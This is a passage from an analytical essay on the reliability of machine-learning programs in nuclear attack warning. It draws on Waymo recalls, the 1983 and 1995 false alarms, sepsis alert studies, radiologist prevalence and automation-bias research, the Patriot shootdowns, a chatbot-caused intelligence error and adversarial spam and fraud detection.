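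Closed freeway lanes have been harder still. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities because its cars had trouble with construction zones (SFist, 2026), and in June it recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, a car might not recognize a construction zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The cars later returned to freeways, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes from October 1 to November 6 and three on November 9.

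Another car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that the first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company took its cars off freeways everywhere. Waymo's November recall covered all 4,488 cars, and the company still had no permanent fix at the end of the month.

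Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

Hogan expects the cars to improve "recall by recall," and he is probably right. That is acceptable because most of these failures hurt nobody and the cars soon encounter the next variation. Warning crews can learn from missed launches in the same way, but they can't rely on it for nuclear attacks.

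### Sunlight on clouds and a research rocket

Warning centers faced unfamiliar situations in two famous false alarms. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. On January 25, 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway.

| | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cause | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | A large research rocket for studying the northern lights |
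| Launch detection | Wrong: nobody had launched anything | Right: it was a real rocket |
| New to the system | The alignment of sun, clouds and satellite | A bigger, higher-flying rocket than usual from that site |
| Knowledge from outside | Ideas about how a US attack would begin; the satellites' short record | Norway's advance notice, which hadn't reached the radar crew |

The Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite lined up in a way the designers hadn't allowed for. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often breaks, as Scharre pointed out in the CSIS debate.

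Both of Petrov's reasons fit Bayes' rule. The small number of missiles made such a signal less likely in a real attack, and the system's newness made it more likely when there was no attack. The second reason is stronger because it is based on experience with machines. The first is based on a guess about American war plans, and a real attack could open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

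The Norwegian rocket looked somewhat like a missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it wasn't heading for Russia. Accounts differ on how dangerous the episode was. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the people who needed it. A program that checked each launch against such notices would have helped, even without machine learning.

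Scharre argued that an AI in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was trained to do. Given the same facts, though, a current language model could probably explain why a five-missile attack makes little sense, if only because its training data contains many accounts of Petrov's story. It is harder to know whether anyone would think to give the model the crucial fact in the next crisis.

Six well-known serious alarms had six different causes: a training tape, a faulty chip, a falling rocket body, Soviet training launches, sunlight and a research rocket. Because no cause appears twice, Turing and Good's formula implies that the next serious alarm will almost certainly have a new one. Six cases are far too few to take that estimate literally, but it would be surprising if another training tape caused the next alarm.

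### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have several ways to detect that a case is unlike a program's training data. The simplest is to flag any case in which the program gives no answer a high probability. This fails when the program gives a wrong answer a high probability. Another way is to measure how far the new case lies from the training cases, using the features that the program's neural network has learned. Engineers can also train several networks separately and flag the cases on which their answers differ.

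These detectors work best on inputs that are obviously unfamiliar, which is where they are least needed. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, leading detectors for a photo classifier had a discrimination of about 0.95 when the new pictures were very different from the training photos, such as close-ups of textures. When the pictures showed new kinds of object that resembled familiar ones, most detectors stayed below 0.8. Newer detectors may well do better, but situations that resemble familiar ones, such as a freeway lane closed by only a few cones, are likely to remain harder to detect.

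Even an imperfect detector would be useful for launch detection. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of the Space Force's 6,500 monthly tracks as unfamiliar, operators would have 325 extra tracks to review. At two minutes each, that would add about 11 hours of work a month, which is little compared with the benefit of catching a type of missile that is new to the filter.

In attack assessment, a flag for unfamiliar data is much less informative. A nuclear attack would look unfamiliar, but so would most serious false alarms. Suppose 99 percent of real attacks and 90 percent of serious false alarms would set off the detector. The flag would then multiply the odds of an attack by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It is still worth having because it warns a commander that the program's score isn't based on data from similar situations.

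### Declining to decide

A program that is unsure can pass the case to a person instead of choosing an answer. Elkan's costs extend naturally to this. Let *p* be the probability of a real event, *M* the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *R* the cost of asking someone who will get it right. The program should ask when

*R* < *pM* and *R* < (1 − *p*)*F*.

Suppose the penalty is 99 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for asking a question. The program should then ask whenever *p*, the probability of a real event, is between about 0.2 and 80 percent. If everyone asks at once and delays raise the penalty for asking to 1, it should never ask. Waymo reached roughly this conclusion after the blackout, when it let its cars decide for themselves at dark traffic lights.

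The rule has two weaknesses. The person may be wrong, as in Austin, and *p* is least reliable for the unfamiliar cases that most need a second opinion. A program therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs and a safe action to take while it waits.

A car can usually stop, but the cases above show that whether stopping is safe depends on the situation. A stopped car may block a fire engine, yet the Cruise car would have done far less harm if it had stayed where it was. Waiting can also be dangerous, as when Uber's one-second pause wasted the last chance to slow down.

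The Space Force's filter can easily fall back on showing a track to an operator. But as the blackout showed, human reviewers can fall behind when many cases arrive at once. If 300 missiles of an unfamiliar type were launched together, reviewing each for two minutes would take ten hours of operators' time. The software would have to present them as one event, much as Waymo now marks a whole district as blacked out.

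### Waiting during a nuclear alarm

In attack assessment, choosing not to launch is the equivalent of stopping the car. A government can safely wait to see whether anything lands if enough of its weapons would survive a real strike, along with someone who can order their use. Otherwise, waiting might leave it unable to respond.

The United States has kept the option of launch under attack, which *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* defines as firing land-based missiles after the enemy has launched but before the enemy's missiles hit. According to Falcone and colleagues, the country adopted this posture in 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. The launch sequence takes at least five of the 30 minutes available, which leaves at most 25 to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and make the decision. Military leaders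 advise, but only the president can give the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes an option between launching at once and doing nothing, which he calls "decide under attack." The president would order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and whatever land-based missiles survive. The president would cancel the order if the alarm turned out to be false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president.

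| President's choice | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The US retaliates, including with its silo missiles | The US starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing | The president may die before ordering a response | Close call |
| Order a delayed response | The US retaliates hours later, with fewer silo missiles | The president cancels the order |

Because of the delay, the president would know whether there had been an attack long before the response was due to begin, whatever a warning program had predicted. A program whose sensitivity nobody can measure does far less harm if people can check its answer before they act on it.

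Falcone and colleagues want this to replace launch under attack, partly because they expect machine learning to make warnings harder to check and easier to trust too much. They argue that the old reason for launching quickly has weakened. Simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggest that hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike, and many Russian silos would be empty afterwards, so there would be fewer military targets to hit.

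Winnefeld would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who is certain of the attack. Land-based missiles respond fastest and are a backup if the submarines' missiles or warheads have a technical fault. He also thinks it would be very hard to get a usable order from a successor if the president died before acting, though the president could largely solve that problem by giving a delayed order in advance.

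The government's case for being able to launch promptly rests on deterrence. The 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, said that this ability discourages a surprise attack, preserves options and gives the president as much time as possible to decide. In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) replies that the submarines alone could destroy any attacker, so a surprise strike would be suicidal. He criticizes the review for never comparing the danger of such a strike with the danger of launching by mistake.

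That complaint is fair, but the comparison would be lopsided because there are false alarms on record to study and no attempts at a disarming first strike. Supporters of prompt launch can say that the posture has prevented such attempts, and no data could prove them wrong. The argument for waiting is also stronger for the United States than for a country with few submarines at sea or a single vulnerable command center, and the alarms of 1983 and 1995 occurred in the Soviet and Russian warning systems.

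Winnefeld admits that his option could still end in a mistaken strike. There would have to be a false warning, the president would have to order the delayed response, and then the president or the whole command system would have to be lost before anyone could cancel it. He calls the odds minuscule, which is reasonable in peacetime. In a conventional war, however, a single attack on satellites and communications could both cause the false warning and cut off the president, so multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would give far too low a number. Falcone and colleagues see a similar weakness if an enemy deliberately fakes the warning. They respond that in a false alarm no warheads would have destroyed the remaining ways to communicate, so the president would probably still find a way to call off the strike.

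## People who check rare alarms

A president can call off a mistaken strike only if somebody notices in time that the alarm was false, which is the job of the people who check the machines. People start to ignore alarms when most of them are false, which hospitals call alert fatigue. They may also accept a machine's output without enough checking because it is nearly always right, which is called automation bias.

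A warning center could have both problems at once. Only about one in 241 tracks that pass the Space Force's filter is a real launch, so an operator has good reason to expect the next one to be false. But an attack assessment program would correctly report "no attack" every day, so its users might come to trust whatever it reported.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

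*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, a precision of 12 percent. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33 percent. An alert was weak evidence of sepsis because it raised the probability only from 7 percent, the rate across all stays, to 12 percent.

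The burden looks worse if we count only the patients whom an alert might have helped. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients that the model correctly flagged, so staff would have had to look into 38 alerts for each of the remaining 183.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's discrimination in other hospitals' tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

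Epic released a second version in 2022, based on decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. About 3 percent of the visits involved sepsis. The researchers set each version's threshold to catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases, which allows their precision to be compared.

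| | Original model, Michigan (2021) | Original model, four systems (2026) | Version 2, four systems (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (chosen) | 60% (chosen) |
| Precision | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at best one in four patients it flags has sepsis. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of a case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

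Even the 60 percent figure somewhat overstates the model's sensitivity. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these were 30 percent of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there to about 42 percent. Catching 60 percent of the remaining cases took a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a threshold copied from one hospital could perform very differently at another. Wong and colleagues also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

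In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. About 90 percent of the participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so if a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. If hospital staff did this with the original Epic model and chose at random, they would answer 12 percent of the alerts, the share that were real, and catch 4 percent of the sepsis cases. Real nurses don't choose at random, since they can look at the patient, but a program's measured sensitivity is still only an upper limit on the share of cases its alarms will help anyone catch.

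### Missing what seldom appears

Even without a machine involved, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

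Some of this may be an artifact of laboratory experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people who have pressed the "no" button hundreds of times may press it again before thinking. But radiologists seem to be affected too, and they write reports instead of pressing buttons as fast as they can.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a Boston hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancers made up about 1 percent of what the 14 radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30 percent. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were now found by all six radiologists, and each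 of the other eight was found by at least one.

This is good evidence that the cancers were visible. It is weaker evidence that radiologists missed them only because they were rare, since the radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues saw no way to avoid this difference. If they had raised the share of cancers in the clinic to 50 percent, everyone would have noticed, and a laboratory test at 1 percent would have required thousands of normal images. They argue that people are unlikely to try harder in an experiment than with patients they believe are real, which seems right.

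The radiologists' caution was partly reasonable. When the share of cases with cancer falls from 50 to 1 percent, the odds of cancer fall from even to 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, a shadow on an image then has to be 99 times stronger evidence to justify the same suspicion. But it is a mistake to consider only how rare cancer is. As in Elkan's rule, the probability at which a doctor orders more tests should depend on the harm of a missed cancer, which is no smaller when cancers are rare.

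People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these rare items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A launch crew that regularly sees one country's missile tests might therefore overlook a type of missile it has hardly ever seen.

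The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this also increased false alarms. Other researchers showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, but this didn't help. One group asked people to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect disappeared, but it came back in a later study that also asked people to judge whether the item they had picked was a target.

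### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the opposite error in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a standard category, from clearly harmless to very probably cancer. Each image came with a suggested category that the researchers had written themselves but presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

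| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These drops are large, though smaller for radiologists with long experience. Even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study also counted radiologists as wrong if they were one category off, so the figures aren't rates of missed cancer, and few hospitals would keep a program that was wrong in 30 percent of cases. In the MASAI trial, which tested a real program on real patients, AI support didn't lead to more missed cancers. A good program can therefore be worth using despite automation bias, but having a radiologist check the results is a weak safeguard against a bad program.

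The effect of experience is discouraging for attack assessment. The best radiologists had read many thousands of mammograms and often learned afterwards which patients had cancer. Warning officers gain similar experience with launches and false alarms, but none has ever seen a nuclear attack. In their ability to avoid missing one, they all belong in the top row of the table at best.

### Trust from quiet days

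Falcone and colleagues describe how people could come to trust such a program too much. Because attacks almost never happen, it will keep correctly reporting "no attack", which convinces operators and leaders that it is more accurate than it is. Falcone and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when operators see only a verdict instead of the radar data behind it, and in military organizations, where people learn to trust their equipment.

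Their argument is right about missed attacks, since a program that could only report "no attack" would have the same record. The quiet days provide some evidence about false alarms, though less than people might think. Suppose a program reports once a day and has been right for 10,000 days, or 27 years. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could still be 3 in 10,000 a day. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the odds could be 300 to 1 that the program's first alarm is false, even if it never misses an attack.

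An alarm that has never gone off before is more frightening than one that goes off every week. An officer who has watched the program for years without a false alarm might take that record as proof that the first alarm is real.

### Fake weapons in real suitcases

Airports use a standard method called threat image projection to keep screeners alert and measure their mistakes. It inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the machine immediately reveals that it was fake. A screener whose monthly score falls too low has to take more training. Many countries require the system, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

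The inserted pictures let a supervisor count exactly how many fake weapons got through, which isn't possible with real ones.

They may also make screeners better at finding real weapons. Becker and colleagues had students search for the letters T and O among similar letters, and added test searches that always contained one of the two. When one letter made up 80 percent of the test targets, students' detection of that letter in the real searches rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. In another of their experiments, eye tracking showed that people looked more at shapes that resembled the frequent test target, which may explain the difference.

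These were students looking at letters, and an airport would have to insert pictures of every type of weapon to get the same benefit for each type. Becker and colleagues mention earlier research in which detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't, but the performance data are classified. Evidence from medicine is less favorable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

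High scores on inserted pictures also don't guarantee that a checkpoint works. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers could choose how to hide the items, including on their bodies, where an X-ray of a bag would not show them.

Launch detection could use the same method, because the Space Force has recordings of real launches to insert. About 1,300 tracks a month would pass the filter, about five of them real launches. Adding 50 recorded launches a month would raise the share of launches in the tracks operators see from one in 241 to about one in 24. Operators would also be tested on 600 known positives a year, more than real launches would provide in nine years. If operators caught all 600, the rule of three would put their miss rate for such launches below 0.5 percent.

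The recordings would have to include many types of missile, since the students improved mainly on the target they practiced most. Operators might also raise more false alarms, as Wolfe's searchers did after the bursts of frequent targets. False alarms at this stage add some work, because later steps check each report.

### The fake attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Simulated data made for training and testing had entered the live warning system, where it looked just like real data. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

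NORAD had put fake threats on real screens, as airports do, but without the protections that make this safe.

| | Airport scanner | Boston breast clinic | NORAD, November 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fake | One weapon in a passenger's bag | 100 mammograms under invented names | An entire Soviet attack |
| Who saw it | One screener | One radiologist per image | Several command centers |
| How they found out | The machine revealed it at once | A notice appeared when they tried to file an abnormal report | They checked with the sensor sites |
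| Did it affect real operations? | No | No, the researchers blocked it from official records | Yes, aircraft took off |

The clinic's arrangement is the best model for a warning center. The radiologist could treat the image as real until filing a report, when the system intervened. A warning center could mark every simulated track with a label that operators can't see but every computer checks. After the operator made a decision, the software would reveal the test before any message left the room.

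Labels on test data can fail too, as the zeros that marked NORAD's test messages did in 1980. Engineers could instead label the live data and have computers block any unlabeled data. If a label failed, the computers would then block a real warning instead of passing on a false one, so this is safer only if other sensors, on separate lines, would still report the attack.

After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD built a separate facility for testing software, away from the live computers. Physical separation protects against faults that nobody has thought of, and it should remain the rule for simulated attacks. If 600 fake launches were inserted a year and one in 10,000 lost its label, this would happen about once in 17 years and add one more to the thousands of false tracks that operators already deal with. A fake attack that lost its label would repeat the 1979 alarm, perhaps during a crisis.

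Frequent tests can also make people doubt a real event. On September 11, 2001, when air traffic controllers told the military about the first hijacking, the officer who took the call asked whether it was real or an exercise. An exercise was scheduled for that day. The question took only seconds, but a warning crew has little time to spare and would need a quick, reliable way to get the answer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

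Two military cases, neither involving a nuclear warning, show people accepting a machine's mistake. The first happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American crews were using Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles.

On March 23 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and it received no reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification as the jet changed course. On April 2 Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 that a crew had also mistaken for a missile, killing the pilot.

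The base rate of missiles was very low. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even a classifier that mistook just one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would have produced about 41 false alarms, more than four for every missile engaged.

The crews' training made matters worse. The British inquiry found that it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. The crews had reason to trust the system, since hesitating over a real missile could have killed them, but they had no good way to tell when it was reliable.

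### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) revealed that the report was wrong. A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified it after combining public information with classified intercepts.

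The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying material and stopped the operation.

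CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. One source judged that the report "almost started a war." CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The mistake is still plausible, because each reader could reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked the facts. The same could happen with a warning message. If a program's guess reaches a command center in the same format as a radar report, officers may count it as a second, independent piece of evidence.

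A label would help here as well. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for each output to come with the origin of its data, which is a sensible start, provided the label stays attached when another program rewrites the text. Schuler adds, citing CNN, that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

### Minutes instead of hours

Radiologists can have as little time to look at a case as warning officers have to evaluate a warning. The six radiologists in Boston read 100 cases in about three hours, or less than two minutes each, and Falcone and colleagues' fictional sergeant also has just under two minutes. The important difference is that a radiologist's first reading can be checked afterwards. A suspicious mammogram leads to more images and perhaps a biopsy over the following days before anyone operates. The officials who stopped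 the boarding also had time to go back to the original intelligence, but the Patriot crew had nothing it could recheck in its one minute.

An independent second opinion is also harder to get in missile warning than in medicine. Two radiologists who each miss 30 percent of cancers would together miss 9 percent if their errors were independent. Their errors aren't fully independent, and Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect. But in a missile alarm, ten officers on a conference call may all be looking at the output of one program, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. One call to a radar site adds a lot, as it did in 1979. Operators who are given only the program's conclusion, as in Falcone and colleagues' story, lose this kind of check, which has worked better than any other.

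Drills and inserted test cases are useful for launch detection too. For attack assessment, drills can teach a crew the procedure and show whether people follow it under pressure. But like tests on simulated attacks, they can't show whether the crew would recognize a real attack.

It isn't clear that a warning center should try to correct the prevalence effect at this stage. A clinic wants radiologists to expect cancer more often than it occurs, since an unnecessary recall does limited harm. But an officer who practices against a simulated attack every week might come to expect a real one, and reluctance to believe in an attack has protected the world at least once, with Petrov in 1983. Crews should therefore also practice with false alarms, such as those caused by a test tape, a research rocket or a program that reports a false attack with high confidence. The Patriot crews had too little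 of that training. Nobody can calculate the right mix of real and false attacks in a drill, but if most simulated alarms turn out to be real, crews will wrongly learn to expect the same of actual alarms.

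## Opponents who adapt

No serious false alarm on record is known to have been an attempt to deceive anyone, but a nuclear attacker might well try to deceive the crew and its software. Of the four fields, only fraud detection deals with such people every day. When a bank blocks a thief's payment, the thief tries something else. A tumor doesn't change shape in response to a hospital's new software, and fog doesn't form where a car's cameras are weakest. Other drivers mostly want to avoid a crash too.

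*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a survey by engineers at Booking.com, distinguishes natural drift from adversarial drift. Natural drift includes the change in honest customers' habits during the Covid-19 pandemic. In adversarial drift, fraudsters modify an attack until it gets through, then use that version more often. They also retry old tricks occasionally, in case the company has stopped looking for them.

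### The spammer and the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats the problem of adaptive opponents as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and tests the approach on spam. The filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate email. It blocks a message when the sum of the weights exceeds a threshold. The spammer can add words to a message, losing one point for each, and gains 20 points if the message gets through.

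Suppose a message's score is 12 above the spam filter's threshold, and each of the most innocent-sounding words lowers it by 1.5. Eight such words are enough to get the message through, and the penalty for adding them is less than the 20 points the spammer gains, so the spammer adds them. If a message needed 30 words, the penalty would outweigh the gain and the spammer wouldn't disguise it.

The filter's designer then responds with a new filter. For each incoming message, it calculates which spam messages a sensible spammer would have changed into that exact message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. The new filter therefore treats a message as suspicious if it falls just below the threshold and contains the easiest disguise. Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

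| Filter | Spammer's disguise | Spam missed | Honest messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The spammer got everything past the ordinary filter by adding at most 20 words to each message. The new filter's recovery was just as striking, but it had a big advantage because its design used information about which disguise the spammer would choose and how much effort that disguise took. The spammer also didn't know that the filter had changed. Real opponents have to guess what each other will do and how much effort it will take.

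When the researchers let the spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the game didn't stabilize. Words that spammers had used to disguise their messages became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and eventually the words looked innocent again. Methods for coping with drift usually assume that the data change independently of the classifier, but here each new version of the filter changed the spam that its designer had to deal with next.

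### Paying to look honest

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a more general game, in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision. Its example is a school that admits pupils from homes with many books, because such pupils tend to do well. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody reads.

The school can allow for this if it knows the costs. Suppose it wants families that own at least 100 books, a book costs $10, and every family would pay up to $2,000 for a place. Each family could then buy up to 200 books, so the school should require 300. Families that started with 100 can just reach 300, while those with fewer would have to spend more than $2,000 and won't try. However, families that already had the 100 books the school wanted may now have to buy up to 200 useless ones.

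Making evasion expensive won't deter a state planning a nuclear attack, which would pay almost anything for a good disguise. A warning system should therefore rely on features that the state can't change without giving up the attack, just as a spam filter can rely on the sales pitch because the spammer can't remove it. An intercontinental missile can't reach its target unless its engine burns for minutes, which is one reason launch detection is in a fairly strong position even against a clever opponent. Attack assessment has fewer such features to rely on, because preparations for an attack can look much like preparations for an exercise.

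### Average loss and worst-case loss

Most methods in the earlier sections aim for a low average loss. If *L* is the loss from one kind of attack and *p* is that kind's share of all attacks, the average loss is the sum of *p* × *L* over all kinds. Importance sampling estimates this average faster but doesn't change its definition. When an opponent chooses the kind of attack, the largest *L* matters more than the average.

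A hypothetical bank's investigators have time to check either large payments or bursts of small ones, but not both. The table gives the share of frauds they would miss.

| | Thieves make large payments | Thieves make bursts of small payments |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: check large payments | 10% | 70% |
| Plan B: check bursts | 50% | 10% |

In the bank's records, 90 percent of frauds were large payments. Plan A would have missed 16 percent of all frauds on average, and plan B 46 percent. But once thieves notice and switch to bursts, plan A misses 70 percent, while plan B misses at most 50 percent whatever the thieves do.

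The bank can do better still by choosing a plan at random each morning, with a 40 percent chance of plan A and a 60 percent chance of plan B. Either kind of thief then gets through 34 percent of the time, and neither gains by switching. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that most of the security games researchers had studied have a randomized solution like this one, which is the formal argument for unpredictable defenses. If the thieves never adapt, however, randomizing leaves the bank worse off, because it misses 34 percent of frauds instead of 16.

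A warning center doesn't need to toss a coin to choose between the checks, since software can run both on every track, but running both produces more false alarms. The worst case covers only the methods in the table, so if thieves invent a third, none of these percentages applies to it.

### How quickly fraud detectors go stale

The evidence on decay is more mixed than the theory might suggest. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one of the largest swings, in monthly results for an online payment company's existing detector. With sensitivity held at 80 percent, precision fell from 61 percent in April to 19 percent in May. Thieves may have become better at disguising fraud, but fraud may also have been less common in May. If the base rate had fallen to between a sixth and a seventh of its April level, precision would have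 dropped by this much with no change in tactics.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested two kinds of detector on four consecutive periods of card payments. An anomaly detector trained without fraud labels saw its F1 score fall from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining raised the scores by less than a tenth and didn't stop the decline. A detector trained on labeled frauds showed no significant drop in its ability to rank payments. Most features of the payments had changed over time, but their relation to fraud apparently hadn't.

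Some fraud detectors get worse even when thieves do nothing new. This is a problem for attack assessment, which might have to fall back on anomaly detection. Tax and colleagues add that any change to a shopping website can cause a burst of anomalies among honest customers. New satellites or a large military exercise could well cause a similar burst in a warning system.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase provides a clearer case of an attack ending before a detector could adapt. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of its payments, 16,140 in all, including 813 frauds. Periodically retraining a standard model raised sensitivity by 4 percentage points compared with leaving it fixed. In the eighth week, fraudsters launched a coordinated burst of 206 small frauds. The retrained model caught only 19 more of them than the fixed one, because the fraud labels arrived two weeks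 late, after the burst had ended.

A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 79 more of the 206 than the fixed model, without having seen a labeled example of the attack. This is encouraging for detecting new kinds of attack. But among 55 high-value frauds, it caught nine fewer than the fixed model. It caught six more only after the researchers added rules that a second program had proposed and checked against past frauds. The researchers also found that newer versions of the language models did worse on this task.

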